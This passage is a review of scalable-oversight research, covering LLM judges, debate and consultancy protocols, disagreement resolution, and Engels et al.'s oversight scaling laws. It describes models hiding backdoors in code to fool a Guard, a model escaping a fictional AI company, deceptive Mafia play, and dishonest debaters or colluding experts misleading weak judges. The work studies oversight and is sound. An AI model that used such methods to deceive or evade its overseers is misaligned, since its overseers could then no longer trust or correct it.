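A comparison of GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shows the same limit. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o was hardly better at verifying its answers, because both verifiers missed most of the errors. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. A developer who needs answers that can be checked may therefore do nearly as well with a weaker generator.

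### Judges trained on older models

Verifiers can also go out of date. Developers often fine-tune a small model as a judge, using answers from the models available at the time, then keep using it as stronger models appear. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts the judges' performance.

The main tests used DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems with known answers. Generators were grouped by pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct. The four weak generators scored between 0.17 and 0.26, and the five strong ones between 0.42 and 0.50. Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same generator, and the judge had to pick the correct one. The accuracy measure corrected for judges that favour whichever answer comes first.

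Singh and colleagues trained three models as judges, each in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge to imitate a teacher model's correct verdicts and their explanations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour correct verdicts over incorrect ones. The third method combines SFT and DPO.

Let $J_w$ be a judge trained on weak generators' answers and $J_s$ one trained on strong generators' answers. $A_w$ and $A_s$ are a judge's accuracy on new answers from weak and strong generators, to questions it did not see in training. The four measures are:

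- Future-proofing, $A_s(J_w)-A_w(J_w)$: how an old judge's accuracy changes when it moves to stronger models' answers.
- Refresh advantage, $A_s(J_s)-A_s(J_w)$: how much better a newly trained judge does on those answers than the old judge.
- Backward compatibility, $A_w(J_s)-A_w(J_w)$: how the new judge compares with the old one on weak models' answers.
- Compatibility shift, $A_w(J_s)-A_s(J_s)$: how the new judge's accuracy changes when it moves to weak models' answers.

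| Judge and training | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility | Compatibility shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
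| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

Every old judge did worse on the strong generators' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. This loss is fairly mild, given that the strong generators solve roughly twice as many problems as the weak ones. The largest judge had both the smallest and the largest loss, so its size did not reliably reduce the loss.

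Singh and colleagues write that, under DPO, new training data helps larger judges more, and they report a gain of 7.6 points for the 24-billion-parameter judge. Their charts show a gain of 4.4 points for that judge, which agrees with the other three measures. This is almost the same as Ministral's 4.3 and well below Llama's 7.0, so the charts do not support the claim that larger judges gain more.

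The last column of the table shows that eight of the nine new judges did worse on weak models' answers than on strong models' answers. We would expect the opposite if strong models' answers were simply harder to judge. Much of the old judges' loss therefore seems to come from unfamiliarity with the new answers, which training can fix.

This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that strong generators' errors are harder to catch. The difference in tasks may explain it. A judge given a right and a wrong answer side by side can look for the point where they diverge and can rely on one of them being wrong, while a verifier given a single tidy solution can accept it without making any such comparison.

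Training a new judge from scratch for every generation of models is expensive, so Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, in which the old judge trains further on strong models' answers. They tested this only with DPO. The drop in accuracy between weak and strong models' answers shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9 for Llama, from 1.6 to 0.4 for Ministral and from 3.2 to 0.8 for Mistral. A judge trained from scratch on strong answers was still 3.3 points more accurate than the updated judge for Llama and 0.7 points more accurate for Mistral, but had no advantage for Ministral. On weak models' answers the results were mixed. The published figures for continual training imply accuracies that disagree by three or four points for Ministral and Mistral, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

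New questions often hurt judges' performance more than new generators did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by as much as 10.2 points. The largest judge had the biggest drops under each recipe. A stronger model will usually be given new and harder questions too, so an old judge may do worse for both reasons.

Retraining and continual training both need labels showing which of the strong model's answers are correct. Here the labels came from the answer key. When nobody can reliably check the strong model's answers, a developer has no such labels and must rely on the old judge, so the future-proofing column is the relevant one. Even that column doesn't cover a prover trained to win this judge's approval.

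### Judging without an answer key

Many decisions in research have no answer key. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built *TASTE*, a benchmark in which models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

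Discussion did not increase agreement overall. Across all confidence levels, researchers agreed with colleagues from the other discussion pair 53% of the time before talking and 49% afterwards, no better than chance. Agreement reached 68% only for revised judgments made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only proposal pairs where one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers match the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

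The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, while the weakest of the 19 models scored about 41%. Apart from Fable 5, every model scored close enough to 50% that guessing could explain the result.

A model that guesses at random on 92 independent pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95 of 100 attempts. Fable 5 scored at the upper edge of that range, which Baig and colleagues describe as narrowly above chance. But they tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed at random and independently, there would be nearly a 40% chance that at least one did this well.

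The pairs are also not independent, because some proposals appear in as many as ten of them. If the set is equivalent to 50 independent pairs, a figure chosen for illustration, the range of scores expected from guessing widens to roughly 36–64%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. These gains are some evidence of real skill, but both tests used the same small set of proposals.

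A low score is just as hard to interpret. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would have only about a 50% chance of scoring above the range expected from guessing, and raising that chance to 80% would take around 190 independent pairs. A model that scores 50% may therefore be no worse than Fable 5. But a score well below 40% would suggest that the model consistently picks what the researchers dislike.

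The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is better supported. It is about two and a half times its standard error if the pairs are independent, but their overlap makes this less certain too. The 77% is also an estimate for cases chosen because one expert saw a clear difference, so it doesn't measure how well experts judge proposals in general.

Some of the models' failures have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions to raters not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals prompted by the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain is about three pairs.

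A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither side had made a serious effort. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Better conditions might raise both scores, and it is hard to guess which would rise more.

Models do far better when experiments determine the answer. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score using less than half the computing time. The tasks differ in more than how answers are scored, because a model in TasteVal can also learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. Still, a model that is good at running research doesn't seem guaranteed to agree with experts about which research is worth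 starting.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the noise with a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions. At that size, the margin of error for guessing on a two-way choice is about three points, down from ten. The labels come from peer reviewers' soundness scores, so the benchmark, like TASTE, measures whether a model agrees with experts. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

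## Debates between fixed models with judges of different strength

The least resource-intensive way to test whether an opponent's objections help a judge is to have existing models debate, and to swap in different judges or debaters without training any of them.

### Debates about a hidden story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models read a science-fiction story from QuALITY and defend different answers to a question about it, in three rounds with at most 150 words per turn. The judge could not read the story, as in Michael and colleagues' study, and saw only the models' arguments, in which a program marked the genuine quotations.

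The strongest debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one most likely to convince the judge. Model judges chose the right answer 48% of the time without help, 54% with a consultant and 76% after a debate. Judges who could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between judges with no help and judges with the story. Human judges scored 88% after a debate.

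Khan and colleagues then varied the debaters. They built twenty from four models, using different amounts of selection among candidate arguments, and gave them Elo ratings in a tournament based on how often the judge picked their answers. Debaters won more often when defending the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. As a result, the judge was more accurate when a higher-rated debater faced a copy of itself. The trend also held with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. In consultancy, by contrast, a more persuasive consultant made the judge less accurate, because selection improved the arguments for wrong answers more than those for right ones.

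Much of the effect seems to come from the quotations, so the result may be less encouraging for oversight of stronger models than it looks. Judges did worst when debaters could argue but not quote, better when debaters could do both, and best when debaters could only quote. Stronger debaters also used more genuine quotations, so they were persuasive partly because they were better at finding evidence. That skill favours the debater defending the true answer, but it is of little use in a dispute over a calculation.

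Debate recovered a larger share of the gap when the judge was more capable. Longer debates hurt weak judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy as a judge dropped markedly after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's held steady up to six.

Khan and colleagues also tested debate without hiding any information from the judge. Claude 2 judged debates between GPT-4 models on exam questions and did no better than when it answered the questions itself. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of GPT-4, it did worse than with the best single-model method on nine of ten benchmarks. They suspected that weak judges could not reason well enough about what they read, and suggested trying again with newer models.

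### Debates in which the judge sees everything

Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested whether these results extend beyond QuALITY, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the judge could not see an article that the debaters had read. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and gave everyone the same information. The last task combined text and images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

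Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on every type of task. Its advantage over letting the judge answer directly was much less consistent:

| Judge | Article hidden: debate compared with answering alone | Nothing hidden (text tasks): debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
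| Gemini Pro 1.5 | better | worse |

The right-hand column is more relevant to the capability gap. Gemma 7B was apparently too weak to use the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters and had little to learn from them. Only one of the two judges in between shows a significant benefit, and its p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after correcting for testing three judges weaker than the debaters.

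Kenton and colleagues looked at 12 failures by the strongest judge on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems built from simple statements such as "Fae is a cat". In 11, the judge itself made a logical error. Often the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge failed to act on it.

Results also depended on who chose the answer the prover defended. When the prover chose, it was right on 84% of the text questions with no hidden information. When it chose the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in debate than in consultancy. But they also rejected more correct answers, so debate did not raise overall accuracy. Debate may still be worthwhile in training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

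Stronger debaters raised judge accuracy here too, but only slightly, and mainly when the judge couldn't see the article. Their skill made little difference when the judge had all the information. So the large effect Khan and colleagues found doesn't seem to generalise well.

### Critics that are free to agree

By 2026, both judges and debaters were much stronger. Elasky and colleagues tested proposer–critic debate on tasks where no information was hidden from the judge. The proposer and critic were copies of the same model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same family. The critic opened with its verdict and reasons, and both sides then wrote further speeches. The baseline was open consultancy, which has no critic.

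One task was CodeContests+, a set of competitive-programming problems with hidden tests that check solutions automatically. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and produce the exact output grid.

The study measures judges by macro-F1. For the class of correct solutions, let $TP$ be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, $FP$ the wrong ones it accepts and $FN$ the correct ones it rejects. Then

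$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

The same formula gives a score for the class of wrong solutions, where $TP$ counts the wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 60 of 100 solutions are correct and a judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is 0.375, the average of an $F_1$ of 0.75 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones.

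The table shows macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The critic's lead, calculated from the critics' published error rates, is its macro-F1 minus that of a judge who sees only the solution.

| Prover and critic / judge | Task | Problems solved, %: prover / judge | Critic's lead | Consultancy | Debate | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7 / 65.2 | +19 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
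| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5 / 12.5 | +18 | 76.6 | 90.6 | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5 / 28.8 | +12 | 61.5 | 77.3 | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7 / 59.0 | −6 | 77.7 | 79.1 | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2 / 52.0 | +1 | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped three of the five judges a great deal and the other two little or not at all, by at most 3 to 5 points. Most of the gain came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 61% of them after consultancy and 33% after debate, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 49% and 22%. These results are much stronger than those from debate on comparable tasks in 2024.

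The size of debate's gain over consultancy depends on the prompt. Qwen3.5-35B's original prompt instructed it to be sceptical and construct its own counterexamples. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved, debate hardly changed, and the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues treat the smaller figure as more robust for that pair. They did not try the simpler prompt on the puzzles.

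A commenter on the forum version of the paper objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, and macro-F1 penalises lopsided verdicts even when the judge is only guessing. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts 50% of them at random scores 0.50, and one that accepts 90% at random scores about 0.40. The team replied with figures for balanced accuracy, on which random guessing scores 50% however many solutions the judge accepts. The three gains were still 13 to 14 points by that measure, and somewhat smaller, at 8 to 11 points, in plain accuracy.

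The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. A critic that may agree with the prover is more like an additional grader than an opponent. Debate is appealing because it should work even when one side is trying to win with a false answer, and these experiments do not test that.

### What a useful critic and a useful judge have in common

Elasky and colleagues propose a condition that requires the critic to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge to check the critic's claims rather than summarise them as testimony.

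A programming problem about trees shows how this is meant to work. The program has to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a requested total. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the prover's code only rejects totals below $n$. On its own, the judge ran through the sample inputs, found nothing wrong and accepted the code. In the debate, the critic pointed out the correct minimum. The judge confirmed it and then tried a case of its own, with three nodes and a requested total of 3, which is below the minimum of 5. The code failed, and the judge rejected it.

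As the judge, gpt-oss-20B failed to use the same kind of help. The critic noted that a program gave the wrong output for an input of zero. The judge incorrectly replied that the code handled zero as a special case, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

Claude Opus reviewed samples of the transcripts to see how common this was, recording whether the judge had done any checking of its own. Among correct verdicts, the three judges that benefited had checked in at least 91% of debates. For gpt-oss-20B the share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B from 67% to 53%. No person verified these labels, but small labelling errors could not explain the fall for gpt-oss-20B.

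The data cannot show which part of the condition matters, because both parts held for three judges and both failed for the other two. The gpt-oss judge had nothing to gain from its critic, which was about 6 points worse than the judge working alone, so debate might not have helped even if the judge had checked every claim carefully. Five pairs are also very few for a rule that was found by comparing them.

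The judge's own ability to solve the task does not explain why some judges gained and others didn't. Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles and gained 14 points, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the coding problems and gained nothing. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that a critic may help a judge on problems the judge usually can't solve itself. Checking whether a proposed rule fits every example in a puzzle is much easier than discovering the rule.

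### One critique is enough

Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening did about as well as judges who saw the full debate, and for the three successful pairs the two formats produced the same verdict 94–99% of the time. Extra rounds did not improve accuracy in the two 2024 studies either. For Qwen3.5-35B, stopping after the opening roughly halved the number of tokens used.

The finding fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on a long exchange to narrow a disagreement to something a weak judge can check. But nobody had trained these models to use rebuttals well. The debaters also wrote their speeches simultaneously, and in some transcripts a critic whose error had been exposed repeated it. Rebuttals may matter more once debaters learn to answer each other.

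More argument from the prover's side did not help either. On coding problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one. As judges, Qwen3.5-35B did not improve significantly and Qwen3-4B got 5.6 points worse. So extra computation alone does not explain why the critic helped.

### A minimum level for judges

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added competition mathematics and described the pattern as a minimum level of judge capability. Judges above that level verify the critic's arguments, while weaker judges summarise them and make elementary arithmetic mistakes when they do try to verify. The level depends on the domain. According to the paper, gpt-oss-20B falls short in coding but not in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B falls short in both.

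The mathematics results look different if we compare debate with a judge who sees only the solution:

| Judge, macro-F1 × 100 | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Consultancy made all three judges 7 to 11 points worse, evidently because the prover persuaded them to accept mistakes when it defended its own solution. Debate helped gpt-oss-20B by about 6 points compared with consultancy, but it didn't help compared with showing the judge the solution alone. Only Qwen3.5-35B benefited relative to that second baseline. gpt-oss-20B therefore counts as above the minimum only when consultancy is the baseline. For the coding problems and puzzles, the same three judges benefit from debate with either baseline.

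The update also casts some doubt on how much checking the successful judges do. Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when its critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges are mostly "rubber stamping" their critics, which seems too strong because a judge that only copied its critic would score zero whenever the critic was wrong. Some of the drop must also come from question difficulty, since critics get the harder questions wrong. Still, a judge that relies this heavily on its critic offers limited protection if the critic is dishonest.

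### Letting the experts settle it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that weak judges should not have to referee disputes. In their protocol, two expert models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which their answers depend. On each turn, a model can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer.

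The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two experts answered correctly. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Judge accuracy, % (average over two judges and three datasets) | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
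| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Always accepting the better expert's first answer | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Judges of a debate chose between two candidate answers, one of which was always right, so random guessing would have scored 50%. These judges scored 49.2%, which means they got essentially nothing from the arguments. Their accuracy was more than double that of the judge alone, but the judge alone had to choose among all the options.

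Disagreement resolution did better because the experts effectively made the decision instead of the judge. They almost always reached agreement, and GPT-4o-mini adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases, so its accuracy depended on how often the experts agreed on the correct answer. On the hardest dataset, Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude agreed on the wrong answer more often than the right one, and the judges scored about 38%. Guessing between the experts' original answers would have been more accurate. When each expert argued separately, the judges reached 57–58%.

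Disagreement resolution's advantage over debate varied with the judge. To compare judges of different strength, Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three on each dataset by their unaided accuracy. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups.

Simple algebra explains why the order should reverse. Let $T$ be the share of questions on which the experts agree on the right answer, $D$ the share on which they still disagree at the end, and $q$ the judge's chance of picking the right side of a dispute. If the judge always accepts an agreement, and $q$ is the same in both protocols, accuracy is

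$$T+qD \quad\text{with disagreement resolution}, \qquad q \quad\text{with debate}.$$

$D$ was close to zero, so a judge should hear the debate if $q$, the judge's chance of picking the right side, is higher than $T$, the rate at which the experts converge on that side. A judge with no skill has $q = 0.5$ and should defer to the experts if they usually converge on the truth.

The measured figures are weaker evidence than the algebra because they come only from the GPT-4o and Claude pair, and each is an average over three datasets. The ranking of judges is also uncertain. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini answered 31 of 126 correctly without help and Gemma-3-4B answered 33. Both scores are about what guessing among four options would give, so the difference is little evidence of which judge is weaker.

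A more serious problem is that the protocol assumes the experts are honest. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but say debate is just as vulnerable to dishonest models. That is true if both debaters are dishonest or the judge cannot follow the arguments. But debate ensures that somebody argues against a false answer. Without that, two models that share a mistake, or an incentive to deceive, can present the judge with a false consensus. Losing this safeguard matters a lot when overseeing models that nobody yet trusts.

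### When a little checking hurts

A small experiment posted on a forum in 2026 suggests that giving judges a way to check claims can backfire. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about fictional worlds, using a page-long description that the judge could not see. The judge could ask another copy of the model whether the description supported a particular claim, and that copy answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

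| Share of debates won by the dishonest side, % | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter judge | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| 8-billion-parameter judge | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 | – |

A few checks made both judges worse, though the larger one made no mistakes with twenty checks. In about 60% of the larger judge's new errors, it asked about a basically true claim by the honest debater and received the answer "no". In one case, the description stated that a penalty had been paid but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it. The judge asked whether it had been paid "without dispute", and the checker wrongly answered "no" instead of "not addressed". In about 80% of the smaller judge's new errors, it confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

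Better instructions for the checker might fix the larger judge's problem. The smaller judge's mistake is more worrying because a perfect checker would not prevent it. A weak judge may lack the skill to choose what to check or to work out what follows from the answer.

The experiment used only 106 questions with three debates each, or 39 debates for the column with twenty checks. A model wrote both the questions and the answers, and the judge never saw the two answers without a debate. The larger judge's very low error rate may therefore be partly due to how the answers were worded.

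### Can weak judges gain both the least and the most?

Elasky and colleagues compare debate with consultancy and find that judges below some level of strength gain nothing from debate. Jiang and colleagues compare debate with another protocol and find that switching to it helps the weakest judges most. Because the comparisons differ, these results conflict less than they seem to. Weak judges who do no better than chance after a debate are what we would expect if debate requires a minimum judge strength, and they also have the most to gain from a less demanding protocol.

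Findings conflict on whether stronger judges benefit more from debate. Khan and colleagues found that they did. Elasky and colleagues found the reverse when they kept the coding debates the same and replaced the 35-billion-parameter judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had played the debaters. Debate's gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because consultancy's score rose from 69 to 81 while debate's stayed at about 83 to 84.

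A rough model accounts for both. Let $c$ be how well the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones, $j$ how well the judge can do so alone, and $u$ the share of the critic's lead that the judge manages to use. Then

$$\text{gain from the critic} \approx u\,(c-j).$$

A stronger judge raises $u$ but also raises $j$, which shrinks the lead. On the coding problems, the critic scored 85.6. The 35-billion-parameter judge scored 66.1 with the solution alone and 84.6 with one critique, so it gained 18.5 of the 19.5 points between its own score and the critic's. The larger judge scored 80.1 alone, 5.5 points below the critic, and gained 4.6 of those points.

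When the text is hidden, even a stronger judge can't know what the story says, so the debaters still know much more than the judge. A stronger judge does make better use of their evidence, which would explain why the benefit of debate kept growing with judge strength in the experiments of Khan and colleagues. When nothing is hidden, we would expect gains to be small for very weak judges, largest for judges of intermediate strength, and small again for judges close to the critic's level. The 2024 results of Kenton and colleagues roughly follow this pattern, although the gain for intermediate judges was barely detectable.

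Gemma 7B is probably the best evidence for a minimum level, because it gained nothing even when the debaters had read an article that it had not, and so had plenty to learn. Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20B are weaker cases on the coding problems, because their critics had little or no lead and $u$ cannot be estimated from them. Gemma-3-4B and GPT-4o-mini did poorly as judges of expert-level debates, but a strong model had already got those questions wrong, which probably made the false side unusually convincing.

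A fairer test would keep one strong critic and one set of problems with nothing hidden, and vary only the judge, from much weaker than the critic to equally strong. It would report the judge's score with the solution alone as well as with consultancy. Elasky and colleagues also tried to replace the judge in their weaker Qwen pair, but the new model, Qwen3.5-4B, repeated itself so often that they discarded the results. Giving Qwen3-4B critiques from the 122-billion-parameter model would be more informative, since it would show whether Qwen3-4B gained nothing because of its own limits as a judge or because its original critic was not good enough.

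## Scaling curves fitted to oversight games

Most debate studies compare too few judges to show the shape of a trend. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) played 14 language models against each other in four oversight games. They fitted a curve to each side's skill and used the curves to predict how well weak models could oversee much stronger ones. In three of the four games, overseers improved faster with general capability than the models they oversaw, but the predicted success rates are still low.

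The study calls the verifier the Guard and the prover Houdini. The Guard oversees Houdini, which tries to evade that oversight.

### Two ratings for every model

An Elo rating turns a record of wins and losses into a number. If the Guard has rating $E_G$ and Houdini has rating $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p(E_G,E_H)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises that chance to 64%, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91%, or odds of ten to one. Setting ten-to-one odds at 400 points is a convention from chess. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding the same number to every rating does not change them.

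Each model gets two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, because a model that is good at spotting a hidden fault in a program may be poor at hiding one. With 14 models there are up to 196 pairings of a Guard with a Houdini, and Engels and colleagues choose the 28 ratings that make the observed results most likely. Guards and Houdinis play each other, so their ratings share a scale within a game, but ratings from different games can't be compared.

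The measure of general capability is also a rating, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The models in the study ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, at 1103, to an early-2025 version of GPT-4o, at 1377.

Elo is a logarithmic scale of playing strength, as *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains. A player of strength $\gamma$ has a rating of $400\log_{10}\gamma$, and the Guard's chance of winning is $\gamma_G/(\gamma_G+\gamma_H)$. A slope of $m$ means that a model's rating in a game rises by $m$ points for each Arena point, so a model that is ten times as strong in the Arena is $10^m$ times as strong in the game. That is ten times as strong for a slope of 1 and a hundred times for a slope of 2.

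### A line with two plateaus

Engels and colleagues expect skill at any game to depend on general capability in three stages. A toddler cannot play legal chess moves, so below some minimum a little more intelligence makes no difference. Above the minimum, skill rises. In a simple game such as tic-tac-toe it eventually stops rising, because nobody can play better than perfectly. They write $g$ for general capability and model the rating in the game as

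$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+\alpha(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2\end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is the slope between the plateaus. They call this curve a double ReLU, after a simple function common in neural networks.

Not every game will show both plateaus in the range of models tested. To decide which to include, Engels and colleagues compare a plain line, a line with either plateau alone, and the full curve, and choose the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion, $2(k-\ln L)$. Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the fit. Each plateau adds one parameter, so including it lowers the criterion only if it makes the data more than $e\approx2.7$ times as likely.

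They first tried the curve on Counting-to-21. Two players take turns counting upwards, saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who stops at 16 can always win, because the opponent must then stop between 17 and 20. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning numbers, so the first player can force a win by opening with just "1". The models wrote programs that played the game against each other.

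All three stages appeared. Weak models' programs often made illegal moves, stronger models' programs improved roughly linearly, and the best played perfectly. The first player's upper plateau was higher than the second player's, as expected in a game the first player can always win. A few weak models did better as first player than the curve predicts. Engels and colleagues suspect this is because the Arena ranks some models by how much people like their answers, which may not match their intelligence.

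This is a modest validation, because Counting-to-21 has a perfect strategy that fits in one sentence, so it had to have a low ceiling. Nobody knows of a perfect strategy for finding backdoors or judging debates, so the ceilings for those tasks are much harder to guess.

### Four games

| Game | Houdini's task | Guard's task | Rating as general capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Survive as the one hidden killer | Five villagers vote on who the killer is | Both rise, the Guard's faster |
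| Debate | Argue both sides of a question | Pick the right answer | The Guard's rises, Houdini's stays flat |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a working program | Decide whether the program has a backdoor | Both rise, Houdini's faster |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | Both rise, the Guard's faster |

In Mafia, the killer removes one player each night, and the survivors talk and vote someone out each day. The killer wins once only one villager is left. In one game, a villager named Emma asked Mary, the killer, what she would do differently if she were guilty. Mary avoided the question by complaining that any answer would make her look more suspicious.

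Engels and colleagues conclude that extra intelligence helps more with detecting deception than with deceiving. That may be true of this game, but it has five villagers and one killer, so a better Guard model improves five players at once, and they can pool what they notice. The researchers acknowledge that other line-ups, such as two cooperating killers, could change the slopes.

Debate followed the design of Kenton and colleagues (2024), with three rounds and a judge who could not read the source article, if there was one. The main curves come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On this dataset, the judge's rating rose with general capability, while the debaters' rating stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues describe the trends on the other datasets as similar, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, both ratings are mostly flat.

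In each pairing, one model judges while another argues for both the right and the wrong answer, and Houdini wins when the judge picks the wrong one. A more capable debater makes a better case for each side, and the flat line for debaters suggests that the two improvements roughly cancel out. In 2024, however, Khan and colleagues found that more skilled debaters made the judge more accurate, which would show up here as a falling line.

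The judge's rising line is also ambiguous because TruthfulQA hides no information from the judge. A more capable judge is more likely to know the answer before the debate starts, so its rating would climb even if it ignored every argument. Each dataset also had only 20 questions, so one question that happens to suit a judge moves its win rate against a debater by five percentage points.

Backdoor Code uses 225 competition-level programming problems with correct Python solutions. Houdini proposes five ways to hide a fault, picks one, edits the solution and names an input that triggers the fault. The edited program must fail on that input but pass its normal tests. If Houdini does not manage this within five attempts, it loses without the Guard seeing any code. Otherwise, the Guard judges the program five times, and the majority verdict counts.

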